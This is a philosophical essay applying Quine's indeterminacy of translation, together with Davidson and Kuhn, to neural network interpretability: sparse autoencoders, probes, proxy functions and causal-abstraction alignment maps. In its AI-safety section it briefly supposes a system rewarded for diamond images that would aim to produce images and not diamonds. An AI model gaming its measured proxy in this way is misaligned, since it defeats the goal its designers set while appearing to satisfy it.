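# Could a Machine's Concepts Be Untranslatable? Quine, Davidson and Kuhn Applied to Neural Networks

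## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network learns its task by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. It comes to treat some inputs alike and others differently, and nobody chooses these distinctions in advance. Many of them match distinctions people already draw, such as singular and plural, or praise and complaint. Whether all of them could be put into human terms is partly an empirical question about networks. It also raises an old question in the philosophy of language, which is whether one system of concepts could be untranslatable into another.

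The question arises with a real model, Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports two nearly opposite patterns of internal activity in the model's layer 12, which mark the two ends of a single line. In one text, one end seemed to go with facts about a casino and the other with the search for a buyer. In another text, the same ends seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. The researchers then pushed the model's internal state towards one end or the other while it wrote, and had a second language model judge which way the continuation had gone. The second model judged about 4% of cases unclear when it compared the continuation with examples from the same text, and 71% when the examples came from other texts.

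So the researchers can locate this pattern, turn it up or down, and measure the effects, but they do not know what it stands for. Their best guess is that it marks whichever topic is active in the passage, though they found it hard to rule out some general property that people cannot interpret. They explained less than half of the frequently active patterns they examined.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes designation from interpretation. A *designation* picks out an internal state by its coordinates or by the procedure that finds it, and an *interpretation* states in human concepts what distinction the state encodes. "Layer 12, patterns 7541 and 2009" is enough to designate a state, and scientists can do a good deal of work with designations alone.

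### Looking inside a network

A network's **activation** is the list of numbers it holds at a given stage of its computation. A language model computes a new activation at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. We can think of a list of *n* numbers as a point in a space of *n* dimensions. A direction in that space is a way of changing the numbers in fixed proportion, raising some and lowering others.

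A **feature** is a pattern in activations that researchers treat as standing for one thing, though usage varies. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes features as "interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computations". That definition rules out uninterpretable features, so it settles the question of untranslatable concepts in advance. The first, looser definition leaves open whether anyone can name what a feature stands for.

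One way to find a feature is to train a **probe**, a classifier that predicts some property from activations. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) reviews several related methods. In one, the user supplies examples of a concept and random counterexamples, records the activations they produce, and finds the plane that best separates the two groups. The direction perpendicular to that plane then serves as the network's direction for the concept. The method works well for many concepts, but it can only find concepts that the user thought to test for.

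A **sparse autoencoder** starts from the other end, without labels. Its original motive was that single neurons (the network's individual computing units) often respond to unrelated things; a well-known one in an image model responded to both cats and cars. A leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. To pull them apart, researchers train a second network on the activations of the first. As *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) sets out, an encoder turns each activation $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from that list. Training minimises

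$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises having many entries of the long list active at once, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Each entry is a candidate feature with its own direction. The patterns in Gemma 2 2B came from a tool of this kind. An entry is given a human meaning only when someone looks at the texts that activate it and tries to label it.

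The features recovered from a network depend partly on the tool used. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no general theorem yet shows that these features are a model's unique and complete *ontology*, meaning the kinds of things and distinctions it uses to represent the world. Some researchers now doubt that a separate tool for extracting features is needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, citing an image network with the same size and training data but a better architecture, in which 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. If that holds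 generally, much of the apparent strangeness of networks came from weak tools and awkward designs.

To show that a network uses a pattern they have found, researchers need an **intervention**, in which they change an activation during a run and see what changes downstream. They may *ablate* a feature, which removes its contribution, or *steer* with it, which increases its contribution. Intervention is necessary because a feature can track a recognisable property of the input and still have very little effect. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments on formal languages in which features from sparse autoencoders behaved this way.

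### What untranslatability is not

A state that nobody has interpreted yet is opaque, but someone may still interpret it. Sun and colleagues also found features in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B that made no sense when they looked at which words activated them. The words that these features promoted didn't help either, since most were odd tokens that had rarely appeared in training. When the researchers ablated a pair of these features, the model's predictions became less spread out over possible next words, and the effect shrank when they froze a rescaling step near the output. The pair apparently helps to regulate how confident the predictions are, a role that is easy enough to understand but that looking at words had not revealed.

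Superior ability is also different from having untranslatable concepts. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) recall that the Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players with a move that the player said no human would have made. Anyone who knows the rules can still say where the stone went. Strange goals don't require strange concepts either. The goal of turning the universe into diamond is bizarre but easy to state. An idea that no human community was likely to think of may also be intelligible once someone states it. Pierucci and colleagues separate all of these from their stronger conjecture that models contain "xeno-representations", distinctions with no adequate human counterpart.

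Humans may also have words for concepts that a model does not verbalize. A July 2026 paper from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identifies a small set of internal representations that are poised to become words, and finds that most of the model's features lie outside it. But according to Anthropic's summary, the abilities that continue without that set include using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, and humans have words for both grammar and facts. A concept can also be familiar to us even if it is spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that the many neurons behind a single fact generally represent concepts related to that fact.

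### Three senses of "possible in principle"

People who argue that translation is always possible in principle can mean very different things by it.

**Some finite description exists.** This is guaranteed on a real computer, because it stores numbers to limited precision. At a given point the network therefore has some finite number *N* of possible states. A distinction sorts those states into two groups, so there are $2^N$ possible distinctions. Ten on-off units, for instance, have 1,024 states and $2^{1024}$ possible distinctions, a number with 309 digits, but a list of 1,024 ticks and blanks can specify any one of them. For a network of realistic size, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, such a list may be far too long for any feasible science. (If one idealises activations as exact real numbers, the guarantee disappears, because there are more distinctions than finite descriptions.)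 Such a list is also just a very long designation, and nobody would understand anything by reading it.

**A human could learn the concept.** This is a much stronger condition, and whether it holds depends on facts about people as well as networks. Rane and colleagues use the example of young children who watch someone pour the same amount of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, narrow one, and then insist that the tall glass holds more. The children lack the adult concept of volume, so it would be hard to agree with them on a fair division of juice. They will learn the concept in time, more through experience and teaching than through a definition.

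**A human could state the concept in present vocabulary.** Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue where English has one, but an English speaker can still state the difference by saying "lighter blue" and "darker blue." This is the most demanding sense of "translatable," and it is fairly common for a concept to fail it. Sciences regularly need concepts that nobody could have stated in the vocabulary of a century earlier.

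Much of the disagreement about alien concepts comes from confusing these. If today's English can't express a distinction that a network makes, we need some new words and perhaps some hard study, but no amount of study would help if no human could ever learn the distinction. Pierucci and colleagues sometimes write of concepts that humans are incapable of representing, and sometimes of distinctions for which no adequate human concept is available. Evidence that no adequate concept is available is much easier to find, but it doesn't establish that humans are incapable of representing one.

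### Why people working on AI safety ask

To give a system a goal we care about, or to find out what information it has about something, we have to identify how the system represents that thing. This is the **ontology identification problem**. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates it with the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. In its example, a system predicts its camera images using programs it has found for itself, and the best of these may contain a model of the world that is accurate down to the atom. But the designers can read only the predicted images, and no general rule would let them count the diamonds represented in an arbitrary program. If they reward the system for images of diamonds instead, it will aim to produce images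 rather than diamonds. If they know that the model writes each carbon atom as a 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it, they can count the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. This works until the system discovers nuclear physics and switches to a model of protons and electrons, which may contain no 6s.

Arbital separates two kinds of ignorance. We may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or we may know that and still not know how the system represents them. Only the second is a problem of translation, and it affects the questions we ask a system as much as the goals we give it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) looks for a way to make a system report what it knows, and treats the mismatch between the system's model of the world and ours as a central obstacle. Rane and colleagues make a related point about values. Agreeing with a machine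 that pedestrians matter is of little use if its concept of a pedestrian leaves out people who cross the road away from a crossing.

### Too many translations, none, or some with gaps

A *reading* is an assignment of human-language meanings to a network's activations or features. Someone translating a network might find several complete readings that fit all the evidence equally well but contradict one another. They might find no reading that fits. Or they might find one that works for most of the network but fails for some groups of features that have no equivalent in human terms.

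Räz gives a simple example of the surplus. Where we see a plane, an image network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Both readings fit the pictures of planes. More evidence might settle which reading is right, since we could show the network a shiny barred tube that is not a plane. If it did, the surplus existed only because we had too few pictures. The philosophically interesting claim is that some surplus would remain after every possible test.

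A pattern with too many translations can look much like a pattern with none, because in both cases the labels keep changing. Testing the labels on other texts can tell the two apart. In Gemma 2 2B, "casino facts" and "healthcare" each fail outside the text they came from, so they are not two successful translations of the same pattern. If "whichever topic is active here" works across all texts, the pattern has a plain translation. If that label also fails, along with every other label anyone tries, the failures are weak evidence that the pattern has no translation.

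Three twentieth-century philosophers took up these possibilities with human languages and scientific theories in mind. W. V. O. Quine argued that incompatible translations of a language can fit all the facts, so none is uniquely right. Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a system of concepts nobody could translate makes no sense, because we would have no grounds for regarding it as a system of concepts. Thomas Kuhn held that translation between scientific theories fails only for clusters of connected terms, while most of the surrounding language can still be translated.

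## Quine's argument that many translations fit the same evidence

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who has to work out an unknown language with no interpreter, dictionary or related language. He called this task **radical translation**. The linguist tries to write a **translation manual**, a set of rules for translating any sentence of the foreign language into English. Quine argued that several manuals could fit everything the speakers say, or would say in any circumstances, and still contradict one another. This is his thesis of the **indeterminacy of translation**.

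### From assent and dissent to a dictionary

A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, she has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and see whether he agrees, because waiting for more remarks isn't enough. Suppose three of his one-word sentences mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". He will volunteer only one of them at a time, so a record of his remarks would never show that he would also accept "Animal" whenever he says "Rabbit".

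For this she needs to recognise yes and no. Suppose the speaker usually answers her questions with "Evet" or "Yok". To find out which means "yes", she can repeat his own statements back to him. People tend to agree with what they have just said, so the word he usually replies with is probably "yes". She also needs to know that the rabbit caused his agreement. If someone is away tracking a giraffe, for example, the speaker will agree to that all day, whatever is in front of him. Quine therefore says that a stimulation *prompted* the speaker's assent if he assents when asked after it, having dissented when asked the same question after an earlier stimulation.

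The **stimulus meaning** of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, consists of all the stimulations that would prompt assent and all those that would prompt dissent. A visual stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a short period. Quine defines stimulations as patterns of light rather than as rabbits because a good fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one.

Matching stimulus meanings works better for some sentences than for others. Local people might say "Gavagai" after a poor glimpse of an animal because they have noticed a fly that, unknown to the linguist, lives around rabbits. The problem is much worse with "Bachelor", because the answer depends on what each speaker knows about the man in view. **Observation sentences** are those on which nearly all speakers give the same verdict under the same stimulation. "Red" comes close to meeting this definition,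 "Rabbit" does fairly well, and "Bachelor" does badly.

The linguist can translate observation sentences with only the ordinary risk of error. She can also find the words for "not", "and" and "or", since adding a negation, for example, turns a sentence the speaker accepts into one he rejects. She can identify sentences that he accepts under any stimulation, and check whether two sentences have the same stimulus meaning for him. But *An Unintentional Defense of the Indeterminacy of Meaning?* (Kupffer, 2008) points out that this method gives determinate translations for little more than the observation sentences. It doesn't give them for most of what people say about history, science or religion.

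To go further, the linguist cuts utterances into recurring pieces, treats these as words, and pairs them with English words and constructions. Quine calls these pairings **analytical hypotheses**. They must agree with her earlier results, and they generate translations for all the remaining sentences.

### Where the evidence runs out

Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached part of it and a brief stage in its life. "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" can therefore have the same stimulus meaning as sentences even if the word "gavagai" applies to rabbit parts or rabbit stages, not rabbits. Pointing doesn't settle which is meant, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage.

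Asking the speaker would not settle whether "gavagai" means a whole rabbit or a rabbit part, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes asking as a common response. Suppose the linguist points to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would seem to show that "gavagai" means the whole rabbit, because an ear and a foot are different parts. But her question used a local expression that she had translated as "is the same as". If that expression means "is part of the same rabbit as", a speaker talking about rabbit parts would also say yes. She can keep either translation of "gavagai" as long as she adjusts her translation of "same" to suit it.

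Quine didn't produce two complete rival translation manuals for a real language. He said this would mean translating the whole language a second time, without even the usual hints from interpreters. He later offered a general method, however, for constructing rival accounts of what individual words refer to.

### A proxy function worked through

A **proxy function** is a one-to-one reassignment of what words refer to that leaves every sentence's truth value unchanged. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, uses a small example. Let the function *f* send London to Mount Everest, Everest to the Moon, the Moon to London, and everything else to itself. Each name now refers to the substitute for its old object, so "London" refers to Everest. Each predicate now applies to the substitutes for the things it used to apply to. If *P* is the set of things that a predicate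 used to apply to and *P′* is the new set, then for any object *a*

$$f(a)\in P' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad a\in P .$$

For a relation such as "is larger than", we replace both members of each pair in the same way. Here are three sentences before and after the change.

| Sentence | What the names now refer to | What the sentence now requires | Truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| London is foggy | Everest | The object that *f* sends to Everest, which is London, is foggy | True on a foggy day, as before |
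| The Moon is a city | London | The object that *f* sends to London, which is the Moon, is a city | False, as before |
| The Moon is larger than Everest | London and the Moon | The object sent to London (the Moon) is larger than the object sent to the Moon (Everest) | True, as before |

In the second sentence, "the Moon" now refers to London, but the sentence is still false because "is a city" now applies to Everest, the substitute for London, and no longer applies to London. The function has to be one-to-one, since if it sent both London and Everest to the Moon, "London is Everest" would become true. Sentences about "something" or "everything" also keep their truth values, because *f* only rearranges the same set of objects.

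The substitutes can be as strange as we like. A course handout, *Ontological relativity II* (2019), maps each object to the world minus that object. "Harry" then refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" applies to the world minus any one tall thing, so "Harry is tall" is still true.

Reynolds accepts that sentences keep their truth values under the new reading but denies that the two readings fit the evidence equally well. The new reading of "London is foggy", when spelled out, mentions *f*(London), which is Everest. If we found convincing evidence that Everest had never existed, we would still accept "London is foggy" on a foggy day, but we would reject the spelled-out version. So by Quine's own standard, the two differ in stimulus meaning. We could define *f* so that it maps London to itself if Everest doesn't exist, but Reynolds replies that the spelled-out version would still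 let us infer extra things, such as that *f*(London) exists. This is a good objection to treating the spelled-out sentence as a translation, but it doesn't show that the word "London" refers to London, because reassigning reference adds no new sentences to what the speaker says.

### Words, whole sentences and missing evidence

The gavagai example and proxy functions both concern words. **Inscrutability of reference** is the claim that nothing settles which objects a speaker's words refer to, even when we know which of the speaker's sentences are true. Full indeterminacy of translation concerns whole sentences, so one manual can translate a sentence as something true and another can translate it as something false. Quine first said that the rival translations are not equivalent in any plausible sense. But his thesis casts doubt on the notion of equivalence, so in his *Replies* (1968) he preferred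 to say that each translator would reject the other's translation. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, adds that each manual works if we use it consistently, but a mixture of the two generally doesn't.

Both claims differ from **underdetermination**, where one answer is right but the evidence so far doesn't settle which. A detective with two suspects and no fingerprints has this problem. Quine also believed in a stronger kind, where two theories of physics fit all possible observations, but he did not conclude that there are no facts about physics. In his view, we adopt one of the theories and describe the world in its terms.

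Quine also argued for indeterminacy without his rabbit example, from the claim that different theories can fit the same observations. Suppose that two physical theories, A and B, fit all possible observations equally well, and that two translators both believe A. They have matched all of a foreign speaker's observation sentences with their own. One then translates the speaker's theoretical sentences as stating A, and the other translates them as stating B. The translators agree about physics and about everything the speaker would say, but they disagree about what he believes.

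Quine thought that if two translation manuals fit all the evidence, there is no hidden fact about which one is right. His argument depends on his physicalism, the view that the physical facts settle every other fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the way the average kinetic energy of a gas's molecules settles its temperature. For meaning, Quine thought the relevant physical facts were speakers' dispositions to assent and dissent. If two manuals fit all of these dispositions, no further fact about meaning could make only one of them right.

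The argument about A and B may not add anything. The philosopher Robert Kirk objected that the two translators reach a real standoff only if there are no facts about translation beyond the matching of observation sentences, and anyone who grants that has already granted indeterminacy. This objection seems logically right to me, and it makes the whole case depend on Quine's view of which facts count.

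### How far the replies reach

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that Quine had merely described ordinary underdetermination. Every theory goes beyond its data, but nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees, so Chomsky saw no reason to draw that conclusion about translation. Quine agreed that a linguist's answer depends on a choice of translation manual just as a physicist's depends on a choice of theory. But he said that we have no higher standard than our best theory of nature, so adopting one settles what we count as the facts, and that the choice between manuals remains open even then. This answers Chomsky only if our theory of nature contains nothing else that bears on meaning. If it includes structures inside speakers' minds, as Chomsky's linguistics does, those structures might favour one manual.

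The British philosopher Gareth Evans, in "Identity and Predication" (1975), looked at how words combine. Suppose that "gavagai" applies to undetached rabbit parts and that we have found a local word for "white". A brown rabbit with a white foot has a white part, so speakers should accept "white gavagai" when they see the rabbit. If they accept it only when the whole animal is white, the translator has to reinterpret "white" as something like "part of a white animal". But speakers also use the word of huts and clouds, so the reinterpretation must cover those uses too. Evans wanted a theory of meaning not only to pair sentences but also to explain how people understand new combinations of familiar words, so he thought its structure should match the structure of their abilities.

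This counts heavily against piecemeal reinterpretations such as rabbit parts. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard have defended Quine by arguing that a translator can always make further adjustments, however unnatural. A proxy function makes all of these adjustments at once, so "white gavagai" applies to the substitutes for white rabbits. Evans's demand for an explanation still has some force here, since fog over London explains why people call London foggy, and substituting Everest for London adds nothing to that explanation. But his argument is about words and predicates, and it leaves Quine's claim about whole theories largely unaffected.

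The American philosopher David Lewis proposed in the 1980s that the world helps to fix meaning. Some properties are more *natural* than others because they mark real similarities between things. Having a certain electric charge, for example, is far more natural than being either a teapot or a Tuesday. Lewis held that the correct interpretation is the one that best combines fit with what speakers say and naturalness in the properties it assigns to their words. This deals well with proxy functions, because defining the new meaning of "is foggy" requires the old meaning plus the whole mapping *f*, which makes the new meaning less natural. It is less decisive between rabbits and rabbit stages, especially since Lewis himself thought that lasting objects are made up of stages. It also requires us to accept that naturalness is an objective feature of the world and helps determine what words mean,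 which Quine had no reason to grant.

Markus Werning used a theorem by the logician Wilfrid Hodges to argue that the meanings of observation sentences determine which of their words are synonymous. Kupffer illustrates this with a tiny language in which the sentences *Pa* and *Pb* stand for an apple, and *Qa* and *Qb* stand for a pear. Swapping *a* for *b* never changes what a sentence stands for, so *a* and *b* count as synonyms. But if we add new sentences to the language, *a* and *b* may no longer be synonyms. Observation sentences are only a part of any real language, so the result doesn't extend to the whole language.

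None of these replies refutes Quine outright, but they suggest that rival translation manuals would have to be very contrived. Bostrom thinks indeterminacy comes in degrees and that the actual degree is probably not very high.

### When every internal state is readable

Quine deliberately gave his linguist no access to the inside of the speaker's head. He wanted to study shared public usage, and thought each person's neural wiring was irrelevant even if someone could inspect it. He described the human nervous system as a black box, although he was willing to treat beliefs as states of it.

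Researchers can run Quine's tests on a neural network far better than his linguist could on a speaker. Stimulus meaning depends on what a speaker *would* say under stimulations that mostly never happen, but researchers can give a network almost any input and observe its response. They can restart it from the same state before each question, so that earlier questions don't affect its answers. They can also read its activations and intervene on them.

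This extra evidence can settle many questions that behaviour leaves open. Two networks might use different methods but give the same answers on every test so far, and their activations could reveal the difference. Researchers could also apply Evans's idea by checking whether a network uses the same internal feature for "white" when it reads about rabbits, huts and clouds. If it does, an interpretation that gives "white" a different meaning in each case describes the network badly.

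But a proxy function leaves every weight, activation and output as it was and changes only what we take them to stand for. Suppose researchers strengthen a feature and the model writes more about rabbits. Someone who reads the feature as "undetached rabbit part" can reinterpret the model's text in the same way, so the experiment fits that reading too. People raised a similar objection to Quine, that a bilingual's brain must contain the right pairing of sentences. He accepted that it contains some pairing, but replied that another bilingual could have an incompatible one and still speak both languages in the same way.

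The need to predict one another gives bilinguals a reason to agree on a translation manual, but it doesn't show that one manual was correct all along. In *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, Darmstadter (1974) treats each belief as a set of brain configurations and imagines two bilinguals who have absorbed different manuals. When one hears the other accept a foreign sentence, he assumes that she would also accept his translation of it. He is sometimes wrong, and so mispredicts what she will do. Darmstadter expects a community of bilinguals to settle on a common manual for this reason, though he claims only to have made this somewhat probable. He also allows that they could settle on either manual.

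Prediction is still a valuable test for networks, and if a reading leads us to expect the wrong output after an intervention, we should drop or revise it. But readings that differ only by a proxy function will pass or fail the same tests. To choose between them, we would need something beyond the network's internal workings, such as Lewis's naturalness or the causal links between the network and the things in the world that shaped its training data. Quine's physicalism doesn't rule out counting such links among the facts. His claim that the facts leave meaning open was about dispositions to speak, so it needs a new argument once we include activations and causal history. Theorems about rival readings of networks supply part of that argument.

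### Gavagai applied to AI

Rane and colleagues use Quine's gavagai example to question whether ChatGPT means what we mean by the words it produces. They conclude that fluent use of a shared language isn't enough to show shared concepts, and that we should judge mutual understanding by whether the underlying conceptual structures match. The warning is sensible, but the proposal fits awkwardly with Quine's argument. If he is right that there is no fact about what words refer to, examining the structure behind them won't reveal one, because a proxy function preserves that structure too. Their proposal makes more sense if the problem is underdetermination, where words alone are poor evidence and internal structure is better. They also caution that similar representations in a model and a person don't guarantee that the model uses human concepts in a human way.

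*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis 2024, published in English in March 2026) puts both engineers and AI systems in the position of Quine's linguist. Engineers don't know what a value of 0.42 in some neuron means, and a vision system has to learn what "wolf" means from labelled pictures. Demichelis gives the example of a system that came to treat snowy landscapes as wolves because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. He calls this the inscrutability of reference, but it is ordinary underdetermination, which more varied training data can fix. A picture of a wolf on grass would distinguish the two readings of "wolf", whereas no picture could distinguish a rabbit from its undetached parts.

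He also argues that we will never fully explain how such systems apply a concept and can only offer partial interpretations. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that people learn meaning through use rather than from rules. Even if he is right, a partial interpretation in human terms is still an interpretation, and there is no complete rule for how people use "cat" and "dog" either.

### A surplus of translations

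Quine's linguist can always produce a translation manual, but she could have written a different one that worked just as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that people translate successfully all the time and have good practical reasons to prefer "rabbit" to "undetached rabbit part". If Quine's argument applies to networks, it implies that their activations have many equally good readings. By itself, it neither supports nor rules out the idea that some activations have no reading at all, because Quine assumes that the linguist can complete at least one manual.

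Quine did discuss cases where languages group things differently. Some islanders reportedly call pelicans their half-brothers. They have a short sentence that they accept when they see either a half-brother or a pelican, but apparently no equally short one for half-brothers alone. English has a short sentence for half-brothers alone, but not one that covers both. Quine regarded this as a real difference between the two cultures, which we can establish from stimulus meanings without any analytical hypotheses. We can also describe it in English. A network feature that responded to two things we never group together would be strange in the same way, and just as easy to describe.

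A harder case is translating "Neutrinos lack mass" into the language of people who know no physics. The translator would have to invent words or stretch old ones, and would probably explain that the speakers lack the necessary concepts. Quine agreed with that explanation, but rejected the suggestion that the sentence has a meaning independent of all languages, which English can express and theirs can't. On his view, understanding such a sentence means understanding much of the theory around it, which the speakers could still learn.

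Quine also warned against drawing strong conclusions from how foreign a people's thoughts appear. If their beliefs seem bizarre, we may have chosen a poor translation, and if they seem just like ours, we may have read our own habits into their speech. Researchers who label a network's features can make either mistake.

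## Rival readings of the same network

The claim that a neural network has many equally good descriptions can mean either that networks with different weights can produce exactly the same outputs, or that a single network with fixed weights can have several readings that fit the evidence. Only the second is close to Quine's problem, but the first is easier to see with small numbers, and the same arithmetic applies to the second.

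### Different weights, same outputs

Imagine a network that prices tickets for a group. Its first layer has two units, which hold the number of adults $h_1$ and the number of children $h_2$, and its second layer computes the price as

$$y=5h_1+3h_2 .$$

Three adults and two children pay 21. We can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers without affecting the price, because the inverse undoes whatever the matrix did. Take

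$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and absorb $M$ into the first layer's weights and $M^{-1}$ into the second layer's. The first unit now holds $h_1+h_2$, the number of people, while the second still holds the number of children. The second layer charges 5 per person and takes off 2 per child. Our group has five people, two of them children, so it pays 25 − 4 = 21, as before. "Unit 1" used to mean adults and now means people, and nobody could tell this from the prices. Any invertible matrix would work, so infinitely many networks share this price list.

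Real networks have a non-linear step between layers, which removes most of this freedom. One common step, **ReLU**, replaces every negative number with zero. Suppose the group booked in advance, the two units hold the numbers of extra adults and extra children who turn up, and nobody gets a refund. Two extra adults come and one child stays at home, so the units hold 2 and −1. ReLU turns these into 2 and 0, and the surcharge is 10. In the rewritten network, the units hold 1 (extra people) and −1 (extra children). ReLU turns these into 1 and 0, and the surcharge is 5. The surcharges differ because the rewritten network adds adults and children together before ReLU is applied, so the missing child cancels one of the adults.

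A change of this kind leaves every output the same only if each new unit is a positive multiple of exactly one old unit. That leaves two symmetries. We can reorder the units, and with ReLU we can also scale a unit's input up and its output down by the same factor. Neither affects which inputs a unit responds to. Paulo and Belrose (2025) mention both symmetries in passing in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

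In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, all the layers read from and add to a shared running total called the **residual stream**. No step like ReLU acts on the stream's numbers one by one, so we have more freedom to change them. We can rotate the whole stream and adjust the surrounding weights to keep the network's output the same, much as we can turn the grid lines on a map without moving any towns.

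### One network, two descriptions

Anyone who looks inside the two ticket networks can see that one counts adults and the other counts people. So different weights are a problem mainly for someone who can't look inside, like Quine's linguist.

But a researcher can apply $M$ on paper without changing the network. She reads the values 3 and 2 from the original units, adds them, and reports that the network represents five people. Her colleague reports that it represents three adults and two children. Their reports are compatible, so we have little need to choose between them. Other pairs of descriptions seem to conflict about what causes what.

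In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a system with four on-off inputs, grouped into two pairs. The system answers yes if the inputs match within both pairs or within neither. On one description, it checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results. On another, it checks the first pair, separately works out the answer from all four inputs, and copies that answer to the output. Each description converts exactly into the other, because the second pair matches if and only if the first pair's result agrees with the answer.

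On the first description, changing the first pair's result flips the output, but on the second it has no effect, because that phrase describes a different experiment in each case. In the first, we hold the second pair's result fixed. In the second, we hold the whole answer fixed, so the second pair's result has to change as well. We therefore can't use interventions to determine which description is right until we have decided what counts as changing one thing.

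Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. As Geiger and his co-authors recount, early accounts required only some mapping from the object's states to the program's states that preserved the order of steps. Critics then pointed out that such mappings are far too easy to find. John Searle argued that, by this standard, the wall behind him was running a word processor. These *triviality arguments* convinced many philosophers that an account of computation has to restrict the mappings it allows.

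### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

Causal abstraction is an influential account of when a network implements an algorithm. It treats the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and requires that interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm.

Suppose that a network receives four items and has to output whether the two pairs agree, as in the last example. Given A, A, B, C, it should output no, because the first pair matches and the second doesn't. We then run it on D, E, F, G, where neither pair matches, and copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds the first pair's result into the run on A, A, B, C. If the network implements the algorithm that checks each pair separately, it should now output yes, as it would if neither pair matched. This swap is called an **interchange intervention**. **Interchange-intervention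 accuracy** is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

The first pair's result may be spread over many neurons, so researchers use an **alignment map**, a function that matches a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. In the most common version, a reversible function $\phi$ converts a layer's activation $h$ into a new list of the same length, and different parts of the list belong to different variables. To intervene, researchers convert the activation, swap one part, and convert the result back:

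$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\operatorname{swap}(\phi(h))\big).$$

The matrix $M$ is a very simple map of this kind. For larger networks, researchers train the map by adjusting $\phi$ until as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect.

### Why any algorithm will fit

Most of this research has used linear maps like $M$, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this limit, any network can be mapped to any algorithm. They make five assumptions:

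- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so an activation always identifies the input that produced it.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation would make the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place and leave at least one neuron spare in every layer.
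- The network solves the task.

The algorithm must also solve the same task as the network. So the theorem maps a network that adds numbers to every method of addition that fits, but not to an algorithm that multiplies them. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore the rounding of numbers. They admit that the third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce nearly any output in practice.

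The theorem holds because a powerful enough map can run the algorithm's computation itself. Suppose the input is A, A, B, C. The activation identifies the input, so the map can compute from it that the first pair matches, put this result in its assigned place, and keep everything else about the input in the spare places. The swap then replaces "matches" with "doesn't match". When the map runs in reverse, it combines this new value with the stored information, computes that the algorithm would now output yes, and returns an activation that leads to a yes, which the third assumption guarantees exists. The network never had to compare the two pairs, because the map made the comparison and the later layers only had to output the answer. The full proof builds such a map layer by layer and shows that the spare places always preserve the values of earlier variables.

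### Perfect scores in untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on real networks. They compared maps that use the neurons as they are, linear maps, and non-linear maps made from small reversible neural networks.

They started with the task of comparing pairs, on a network with three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the results for the separate pairs are no longer easy to find there. With non-linear maps, accuracy did not fall. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights. For one algorithm, which copied the first item and then computed the answer in a single step, accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map. Further tests suggested that the maps were too small for this algorithm,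 since the network seemed to retain the first item.

The other main task, indirect object identification, used the Pythia family of language models. If a text introduces Juana and Kristi and then describes Kristi giving a mango to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, which violates the theorem's last assumption, so the proof doesn't cover them.

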